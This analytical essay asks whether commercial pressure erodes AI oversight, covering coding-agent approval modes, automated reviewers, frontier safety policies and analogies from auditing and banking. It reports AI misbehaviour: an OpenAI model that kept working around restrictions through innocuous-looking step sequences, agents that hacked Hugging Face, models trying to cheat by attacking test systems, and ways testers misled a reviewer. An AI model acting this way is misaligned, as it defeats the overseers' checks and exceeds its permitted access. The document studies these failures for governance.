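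### How OpenAI changed Codex

OpenAI has made similar changes to Codex. Early versions had a single setting with three levels (suggest, auto-edit and full-auto), according to *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026). Codex now has separate settings for what the sandbox allows and when the agent must ask. Users can have it ask before running any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask.

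In April 2026, OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex, an automatic reviewer that answers requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same reasons as Anthropic. Users were approving commands they didn't understand, switching to full access, or writing rules that were too broad. Even inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python".

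Trębacz and colleagues also argue that a separate agent should decide on approvals, because an agent trained to finish its task will tend to treat an approval as one more obstacle. They illustrate how this works with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer the other 720 requests. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three.

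OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99% of requests, more than the 97% of prompts that Claude Code's users approve. An approver doesn't have to be tired to approve that many. Judging a reviewer requires knowing how many dangerous requests it lets through. On synthetic tests, Auto-review refused about 90% of actions in which the agent overstepped the user's wishes and 99% of a set of prompt-injection attacks. OpenAI didn't publish results for people on the same tests, so it's unclear whether Auto-review is stricter than the users it replaces. Auto-review's testers also found ways to mislead it.

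OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox gets no larger, so the written limits stay the same. But in OpenAI's example, 713 actions ran outside the sandbox without a person reviewing them first. Whether this widens what agents may do depends on how many of those actions a person would have stopped.

Codex still sends approval requests to the user by default, according to OpenAI's documentation, whereas Claude Code now starts with the classifier. When Codex is used within the company, OpenAI (2026) requires it to stay in a sandboxed mode, so tired users can't switch to full access.

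### A model that OpenAI paused and restored

OpenAI has also taken access away from an agent and then given it back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for hours or days. The model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to it and monitored what it did.

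The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it. Sometimes each step looked acceptable, but the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. A reviewer that checks one action at a time can easily miss this, just as a security team can miss the danger of combining two permissions it granted separately.

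OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

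OpenAI added new tests and safeguards before this widening, which makes it a fairly good example of a justified expansion, though the evidence is thin in places. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. A few weeks without a serious incident can't rule out a problem that occurs once in several thousand sessions, and OpenAI doesn't report how many sessions there were.

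Two later decisions could also weaken the monitor. OpenAI has been adjusting it to interrupt people less often. It says this doesn't weaken the safeguards, but Anthropic's two-stage classifier shows how fewer interruptions can mean more misses. And when the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue. That user wants the result, so the approver and deployer are again the same person.

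### Which changes came with evidence?

By the test of what each widening was based on, these changes look quite different.

| Widening | What was new |
|---|---|
| Users' broad allow-rules and use of bypass mode | Users' own experience and their annoyance with prompts |
| Claude Code's sandbox, October 2025 | Limits enforced by the operating system |
| Codex's Auto-review, April 2026 | A separate reviewer, with tests on real requests and synthetic attacks |
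| Renewed access to OpenAI's long-running model | Further training, a whole-session monitor and a replay test |
| Auto mode as Claude Code's default, August 2026 | The planted-command study, outside attack tests and a stronger classifier |
| Claude Code may push changes to a project's main branch | No published reason |
| Users may turn off bypass mode's last warning before dangerous deletions | No published reason |

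Drift is easiest to see in the rules users set. Someone who permits every Python program after approving fifty prompts has usually learned nothing new about the risk of the next one. The models improved over the same period, so some of the extra trust may be deserved, but better models wouldn't explain why so few people wrote a narrow rule.

The companies' larger changes had mixed origins. Anthropic built auto mode because users were tired of approving prompts, but it also added safeguards and tested them before changing the default. For many people, auto mode is stricter than what they had, because it ignores allow-rules that permit arbitrary code and replaces bypass mode for anyone who accepts the new default. It is looser only for people who had been reading every prompt.

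Anthropic changed what it compared auto mode with. In March it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments and said that it was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. By August it was asking whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The average user is the right comparison for predicting whether the new default will reduce harm overall. But as a standard for approval, it falls whenever users become more careless, and Anthropic's own prompts had helped to make them careless. The August results also don't include a new miss rate for the 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped, 17% of which the classifier had missed. Running those cases through the August version would have shown whether it had improved where it was weakest.

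Some smaller changes are harder to justify. In March, the classifier's default rules blocked the agent from pushing code straight to a project's main branch, the shared version that colleagues build on, because this can skip their review. Anthropic now allows it by default, though the classifier still checks the content and a project can set its own protection. Users can also turn off the last remaining prompt in bypass mode, which appears when the agent is about to delete something such as a whole home directory, through a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously". In November, Anthropic allowed add-ons written by Claude to turn on without asking in auto and bypass modes, even where an administrator has forbidden commands outside the sandbox.

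Some changes did not save users time, which suggests that tiredness alone was not driving them. In June, Anthropic made Claude Code ask before writing files that can run code, even in a mode that otherwise accepts edits automatically. The list of actions that the classifier blocks has also grown much longer since March. Claude Code has become more permissive about routine work and, in several respects, stricter about rare and destructive actions, roughly as one would expect if Anthropic were learning from incidents.

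Anthropic's access rules for its own staff are harder to assess. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it now routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year earlier. It explained that better training and safeguards had made failures less likely, and that because agents were more capable, refusing access meant giving up more benefit. Only the first reason is evidence of safety; the second can justify accepting more risk, but it is also the reason one would expect a deployer to give. Anthropic acknowledges that the possible damage grows as agents gain more access. If failures became a tenth as likely but each did ten times the damage, the expected loss would be unchanged. Anthropic has not published figures for either the likelihood of failures or the damage they could do.

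## Does commercial pressure reach the people who sign off frontier models?

Releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is harder to undo than giving a coding agent a new permission, which a company can withdraw the same day. The executives who approve the release also need the revenue from it. An adviser on these decisions at Anthropic has described strong pressure to find that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities. It is much harder to establish whether that pressure has changed a decision.

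### Who assesses, who decides and who can change the rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divide the work in similar ways.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model | Internal experts, who also draft the Risk Report | Internal tests and expert assessments |
| Criticise or recommend | Other staff, and usually outside experts, comment on the draft | The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation |
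| Decide | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership |
| Oversee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, normally after the decision | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Change the rule | Chief executive and officer propose, board approves | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides, board can reverse |

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group can recommend approving a release, running more tests, or adding stronger protections.

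At both companies, the people who assess a model work for the executives who decide whether to release it. Anthropic has some protection against bad news failing to reach senior people, as happened at NASA, where senior officials never saw the full analysis of the O-rings. The staff's comments go to the chief executive along with the Risk Report, and then to the board and the Trust, and at least 200 employees see the report without redactions.

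Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, checks major contracts against it and approves decisions under it. An officer who reads a requirement loosely can approve a model under that reading. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it made the right decisions.

### Pressure to find that a model isn't dangerous

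Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He advised the Responsible Scaling Officer and led the writing of version 3.0 of the policy. When Anthropic released that version in February 2026, he published a long personal account of why he had wanted the change.

The old policy tied each capability threshold to a set of safeguards. Two upcoming thresholds covered models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme and models that could dramatically speed up AI research. People at Anthropic generally understood that a model past either threshold would need protection against thieves working for a government. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development,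 perhaps for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have damaged Anthropic severely. Karnofsky also thought it would do the public little good, because other companies would carry on. He wrote that there seemed to be enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure and wished it weren't there.

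Karnofsky's testimony is good evidence that the pressure existed, since few employees publicly admit this about their own company. He had a reason to stress it, though, because it was one of his main arguments for changing the policy. His view that it led to no unreasonable decisions deserves less weight. He worked on the policy himself and is married to Anthropic's president, and NASA's engineers also sincerely believed that their judgements about the shuttle were sound.

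Outsiders can partly check one of these calls. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and took judgements "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it doesn't seem to have gained much by finding the model below the threshold. The episode is weak evidence that commercial pressure distorted the decision, but it shows how much discretion the assessors had.

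### How the consequence changes the finding

Karnofsky's mechanism doesn't require anyone to lie. Suppose that once a company finds that a model has crossed a threshold, the required safeguards or delay will cost it C. If the model really is that dangerous, acting avoids a loss of M. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed. Someone weighing only these amounts will want to act if

p × M > C.

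Let M be 100. If the safeguards cost 5, this person will want to act whenever p is above 5%. If the rule requires a long pause that costs 60, they will want to act only when p is above 60%. But the rule makes the action automatic, so they can avoid the pause only by finding that the model hasn't crossed. An assessor who puts the probability at 30% would be glad to report a crossing in the first case but, on the same evidence, would look hard for reasons not to in the second.

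The temptation is greatest when the evidence is unclear, because assessors can then defend either finding. Karnofsky expects a long period in which they can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot yet convince others that it is dangerous.

If rivals carried on and a pause avoided only a tenth of the loss, its benefit would be at most 10, which is less than its cost of 60 however likely the loss was. If a rule still required the pause, even assessors who cared a great deal about safety would be under pressure to avoid the finding that triggered it.

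Counting harm to everyone changes the result. If the total loss is 1,000 and a pause still avoids a tenth of it, pausing makes sense when p is above 60%. A pause might also do more good than calculated here, by convincing governments that the danger is real. Karnofsky expects the opposite in the current political climate. He thinks a company that paused alone would look alarmist and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire staff. Much of the argument over version 3.0 is about which of these effects a pause would have.

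### Taking the consequence away

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 largely removed this costly constraint by moving the most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

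In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it grades itself. If Anthropic thinks a model poses significant risks, it has to say so in the Risk Report, even if rivals' models are as bad, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. Karnofsky expects the reports to be more honest because an unwelcome conclusion no longer forces a pause.

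Critics replied that the change was itself a widening, because Anthropic had promised to stop if it couldn't make a model safe and dropped the promise as its models approached the point where it might have had to stop. They saw the burden a finding would impose as the whole purpose of the policy, since it gave the company a strong reason to have safeguards ready in time. Some said that people had chosen careers partly because they believed the promise. Karnofsky answered that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, which had contained an escape clause from the start, and that he couldn't recall seeing promises as firm as the critics described. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that the policy was more binding.

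The escape clause had itself grown, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain in an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

| Version | When Anthropic could do less than its strictest standard |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
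| 3.0, February 2026 | Normally; the strictest safeguards depend on what competitors do or on Anthropic having a clear lead |

An exception for emergencies became the ordinary rule in less than two and a half years. Anthropic said it made the change because of its competitors and what it can realistically achieve, and did not argue that theft by a government had become less dangerous or that a new safeguard made the old requirement unnecessary. The change therefore fits the definition of drift, at least for future models. It could still be the right decision, just as FedRAMP may have been right to approve a Microsoft product that agencies could no longer easily abandon.

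Williams and Freund were hostile to the new version at first but became more positive. They point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and they prefer an open admission to a promise that the company would break. However, they worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Eleven companies had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one.

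The two researchers worried less than others about the lost promise partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. If they are right, dropping the promise changed little in practice, but for more than two years the policy had looked stricter than it was, and anyone who relied on it to hold back a dangerous model was mistaken.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. One is when it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate its research and no competitor is close. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither is likely in a close race that includes a careless company, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

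### Moving the next threshold

The new policy still leaves some reasons to avoid an unwelcome finding. A model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research can trigger an outside review as well as the promises to delay. Anthropic has revised the definition of this threshold twice since February.

Version 3.0 referred to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic said it meant the overall rate. This is harder for a model to achieve, since doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress.

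The July wording covers a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other things slow it down. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI tools, but the tools keep it at that old speed. AI has then doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been, even though the overall rate hasn't changed. This doesn't count as crossing the threshold unless the models could also replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost.

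Anthropic reasonably explains that it wants to detect AI progress feeding on itself, and that a steady overall rate of progress suggests this hasn't begun. But both times it chose the reading that is harder for a model to meet. That could be a coincidence if Anthropic was only clarifying its words, but it could also reflect pressure to avoid finding that a model met the criterion.

Other changes since February have made the policy stricter. The Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also disclose where it has removed material from the public version. But it no longer shows the full report to all staff with regular clearance, saying that doing so would expose sensitive information as the company grows.

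### When people have to explain an exception

Karnofsky also describes an easier way to discourage risky approvals. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. These sometimes block legitimate scientists, so customers ask for exemptions, and staff decide which to grant. In 2025, the company published a report explaining why it considered these protections adequate.

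Since then, Karnofsky has seen many decisions about whether to grant an exemption or change how the classifiers work. He says colleagues have often pointed out that they would have to explain a change in the next update of the report. He thinks this generally discourages changes that would increase risk but still lets staff make them when there is a good reason.

This is one person's recollection, and Anthropic hasn't published how many exemptions it granted before and after the report. Still, the effect is plausible, because an exemption granted for a good reason is easy to explain publicly, while it is embarrassing to admit that the only reason was a large customer's complaint. For years, Meta's employees could add an advertiser to the cross-check lists without explaining why to anyone outside the company.

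The new Risk Reports extend this practice. They must describe noteworthy changes in Anthropic's safeguards, including temporary ones, and how these affect overall risk. An exemption can still be left out if the authors don't consider it noteworthy, so the reports' effect depends on who decides what to include.

### Stronger safeguards without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. It had not shown that the model was dangerous. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, Karnofsky said that the company still lacked compelling evidence either way.

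A company that always favoured revenue when in doubt would have waited for that evidence. The new safeguards took work from many departments and sometimes annoyed paying customers. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would be much easier to misuse for weapons if the policy hadn't forced the company to set this goal.

But in the same month, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to achieve. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model. The company argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal one. This may be correct, but Anthropic could have made the argument when it first wrote the standard, rather than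 in the month when it had to meet it. Karnofsky thinks stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available.

Anthropic therefore applied the threshold cautiously by adopting ASL-3, which on its own would suggest that the company resisted pressure. But it also eased one of the resulting requirements in the footnote, which on its own would suggest that it gave in.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

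Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let the company relax its safeguards if a less careful rival releases a comparably dangerous system. It must meet conditions on disclosure and overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI must also first confirm rigorously that the risks have changed.

A company could meet all these conditions and still end up far below its old standard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 60%. OpenAI could drop to 70% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the extra risk is small, because attackers can already use the rival's model. If four other developers reason the same way, each adds little to the danger, but they all end up with safeguards only slightly better than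 those of the least careful company.

The requirement to announce the change is probably the most useful condition, for the same reason Anthropic's published report discouraged exemptions. The condition about overall risk is weaker because OpenAI's own leadership decides whether an increase is meaningful. OpenAI's board, unlike Anthropic's, doesn't have to approve this kind of argument in advance.

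### The Astra delay

OpenAI's best evidence that safety findings can hold back its products comes from August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI had run the tests over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before.

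The framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model for risky actions whenever it was used as an agent. Earlier, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, it had stopped some frontier training for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

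OpenAI also at first limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. This was a commercial sacrifice, since Fortune (2026) reports that the company saw sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer.

The delay was short, however, and OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI gave some evidence for this. In tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The previous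 model tried to cheat 56% of the time with its usual safeguards off, and Astra never did.

These are large improvements, but they don't show whether Astra was safe enough to release. The model still complied with 8.5% of the jailbreak requests, although OpenAI has further safeguards that may block these. The framework sets no numerical threshold for sufficient safeguards, so OpenAI decided how good they had to be while also wanting to sell the model.

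Caution was also unusually good for business in August 2026. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, and a second break-in by a more capable model could have driven away customers and invited regulation. Companies shopping for cyber defence could see from the Critical rating that Astra was the strongest model OpenAI had ever tested. A better test would be a costly delay when nobody outside the company was watching, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

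In both the ASL-3 and Astra cases, the company could also meet the requirements without stopping for long. Anthropic's next thresholds would have required protection that Karnofsky thought the company couldn't build in time, and Anthropic changed the requirement before any model had crossed those thresholds. These are too few cases to establish a pattern, but they match what his mechanism predicts. The two cautious decisions are therefore a poor guide to what either company would do if a finding meant waiting two years.

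According to Axios, OpenAI presented the rewrite of its framework as part of a general tightening of standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, gives that account some support. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Such a requirement would give approvers a say much earlier, before the company has spent most of the money and has a finished model to sell.

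### A reorganisation, a resignation and three dismissals

OpenAI's decision to break up its Preparedness team could bring safety work closer to the people who train the models, or it could leave nobody whose main job is to warn that a model is too dangerous. The reorganisation would look the same on paper either way. The outcome depends on whether the people who now do the assessments report to managers who have launch dates to meet.

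David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned that autumn after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the company's culture more than the absence of any particular rule.

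Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI laboratories to run more like nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

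Robinson was in a good position to see whether launch dates rushed the safety work, since his reports accompanied the launches. But writing a report is different from deciding whether to release the model, and a complaint about culture doesn't show that OpenAI approved a particular model against the evidence. His criticism of iterative deployment would also apply to a company under no commercial pressure that sincerely believed it learned most from real use. People who resign in protest are likely to be among the most worried, while those who stay have salaries and shares that depend on the company.

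OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They say they acted within their jobs and the company's norms at the time, and deny rumours that they leaked a story to the press. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and says OpenAI was still writing its rules for such work while he was doing it. Balesni was talking to other companies about keeping AI models' reasoning readable,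 and says he kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it. She says she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the investigation. Even if the researchers' account is accurate, it doesn't show that OpenAI punished them for opposing a launch. But the researchers had worked on the evidence that approvers need, and they say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, the Safety Advisory Group may hear less about problems even though its formal powers are unchanged. Before the dismissals, staff evidently felt able to disagree in public, since 394 of them had signed a petition about the pace of frontier AI development.

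### The missing record of refusals

Neither company publishes which requests its approvers refused or how often executives overruled advice to wait. The public hears about cases that someone has a reason to disclose. A company will announce a delay that makes it look responsible, and a former employee may describe a decision that made the company look reckless. Smaller concessions, such as an assessor softening a sentence in a draft after a difficult meeting, are not announced.

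To fill this gap, an investigator would need the reviewers' first response to each request and a record of what changed before they agreed, as well as their final decisions. Suppose OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed 20 releases and recommended approval for all of them. The final decisions alone wouldn't show whether the product teams had fixed every serious problem before asking or the group had stopped raising objections that it expected to lose. The approvals would look sound if most of the changes made before approval were new safeguards, but not if most were new wording.

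Anthropic's Risk Reports partly do this. They have to discuss decisions since the last report to use certain powerful models inside the company, and whether those decisions still look reasonable given what the company has learned. But Anthropic doesn't have to list the releases or exemptions that its officer turned down, or those that the chief executive approved over the officer's objections. The FDA published its reviewers' objections to Elevidys along with the decision to overrule them. AI developers would have to remove some details about dangerous capabilities before publishing similar objections, but they could safely publish how often leadership rejected its safety advisers' recommendations each year.

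## Does a separate approver help, and what keeps its judgement independent?

Several of the approvers described so far gave way to pressure, but their organisations might have done worse without them. To find out whether a separate approver helps, researchers have to compare its decisions with similar ones that deployers made alone. The mortgage records of a large German bank allow an unusually good comparison.

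### A second opinion on mortgages

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studies a bank that paid its loan officers according to how much they lent and its risk managers a fixed salary. A loan officer could approve a safe-looking application alone but needed a risk manager's approval for a riskier one. If too many loans went bad, people at the bank blamed the risk managers. Berg found that involving the risk managers cut defaults by more than half.

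The bank could easily have missed this because its risk managers saw the riskier applications. Within two years, 2.81% of the loans that officers approved alone had defaulted, compared with 3.18% of those that also went through a risk manager. To measure the effect of the review, Berg needed to compare loans that were otherwise alike.

A change in the bank's rules made that possible. The bank's software rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 12. From May 2009, applicants who wanted to borrow between 90% and 100% of a home's value needed a risk manager's approval if their rating was 6 or worse. Only 2.54% of those rated 6 defaulted, compared with 4.36% of those rated 5, even though those rated 6 should have been slightly more likely to default. Before the change, defaults did not drop between the two ratings.

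The working version of the paper, Berg (2014), estimates the effect in two ways from 76,372 applications. The first compares loans on either side of the cut-off and gives a 66% reduction in the odds of default. The second compares loans that needed a risk manager only after May 2009 with loans whose treatment never changed, and gives a 59% reduction.

Some loan officers seem to have avoided the review by changing the figures they entered until the cut-off no longer required one. The bank had kept their first entries, so Berg could sort the loans by those instead. Doing so lowered the estimated effect from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points in the version of the analysis that allows this check. An engineer might similarly reword a request for an AI permission so that it no longer needs the security team's approval, and a company that keeps only the final wording would have no record of the change.

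The risk managers had no better information than the loan officers. They all worked in one city, never spoke to the borrowers and relied on documents the loan officers sent. Their advantage doesn't seem to have been experience either, since they reduced defaults about as much for experienced loan officers as for inexperienced ones. Berg attributes it to their having a reason to look for problems. In one case, a couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed work they couldn't afford. The loan officer had a reason to overlook the repairs, and the risk manager rejected the application.

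The rejected loans would probably have lost the bank money. Suppose 5% of applicants would default without a review. The risk managers accept 80% of applicants, as they did at this bank, and only 2.5% of those accepted default. If the review works only by rejecting bad loans, 15% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, because 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 15 = 5. That is 7.5% a year. The bank expected to recover about 69% when loans like these defaulted, so it would have lost about 2.3% a year, compared with a profit margin of around 1%.

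But the review may also have discouraged loan officers from submitting bad applications, in which case the rejected ones were less risky than this. In a 2014 talk, Berg compared risk managers to the devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints in the Catholic Church. Berg said the church rarely rejected a candidate, because having someone there to object was enough to keep the proposals sound. In *Session on "Risk Management"*, DeYoung called the results large and very robust but wanted to know more about what caused them.

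This is good evidence that a separate approver can make better decisions than a deployer acting alone. It applies less well to AI permissions, because the bank could count its bad loans within two years and knew who was to blame. A security team whose mistakes might not be discovered for a decade has less reason to look hard for problems.

The study also doesn't test whether the risk managers became more lenient over the years. They could have, because the bank had an implicit understanding that they would accept a certain share of applications, which was meant to stop them from refusing too many. Suppose 20 of every 100 applications are bad and the risk managers reject exactly those. If the number of bad applications then rises to 40 and the risk managers still accept 80, at least 20 of the loans they approve will be bad, even if they judge every application perfectly. An AI company that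 expects its security team to approve a fixed share of requests would have the same problem whenever engineers started making riskier requests.

### Auditors whom the plants couldn't choose

The bank's risk managers didn't depend on the loan officers for their pay, but pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were paid by the factories they audited. Factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, and each factory chose its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happened when factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

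Gujarat already had rules against dishonest audits. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

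The table shows readings of fine particles in the plants' boiler smoke. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of what the law allowed.

| Readings | According to auditors | According to independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, over the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system, just under the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system, just under the limit | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

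The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or by 0.11 to 0.14 if one limits the influence of a few extremely high readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues found that the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for those plants, so their owners had the most to fear from an honest report.

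The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The bonus for accuracy probably mattered, since auditors reported sharply higher pollution when it began. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts would do little alone. For example, a randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements.

AI companies that hire outside assessors choose and pay them, much as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system and Microsoft did for its government cloud. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, which an independent body could use to assign assessors and repeat some of their tests. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can assess a frontier model and many of their staff have worked with the developers. Drawing one of five candidates at random would still be better than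 letting the developer choose.

### Too little time, or a stake in the past

Independence does little good if approvers don't have time to think. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman showed this in a 2017 study of examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who don't work for the inventors whose applications they judge. When the office promotes examiners, it cuts the time it allows them for each application, and those at the top of the scale get about half as long as those near the bottom.

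Frakes and Wasserman followed individual patent examiners through their promotions. After a promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the additional patents tended to be weaker. Because the study compared examiners with their own earlier decisions, the change can't be explained by lenient examiners being promoted more often. Growing experience wouldn't explain the weaker patents either, though it could help examiners recognise good applications more quickly.

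An AI company's security team would face the same squeeze if requests grew faster than its staff.

An approver can also become attached to past decisions. Berg explains that a loan officer who has looked after a borrower for years is reluctant to report bad news, because it reflects badly on the officer's earlier judgement. A 2010 study by Andrew Hertzberg, José Liberti and Daniel Paravisini examined a bank that regularly moved borrowers from one officer to another. It found that officers who expected to hand over a borrower soon gave more accurate reports, with more bad news in them, because admitting a problem was better for their careers than letting a successor discover it.

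A company could use this by having a different person decide whether to renew each AI permission. An expiry date prompts a review, but it helps less if the person who granted the permission also decides on its renewal, since refusing may look like admitting a mistake. However, a new reviewer has to learn how the system works. The bank Berg studied instead had each loan officer always deal with the same risk manager. The two could learn how far to trust each other, but a risk manager may find it harder to refuse a colleague after years of working together.

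Rotation isn't enough by itself either. Gujarat's three-year limit forced factories to change auditors regularly, but they could still choose a lenient replacement.

### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The closest match to an AI developer's own safety staff may be the Boeing employees who check parts of new aircraft on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has too few engineers to check every part of every new aircraft itself. These employees know the aircraft well and can examine a design long before it is finished. But Boeing pays them and loses money when they delay an aircraft.

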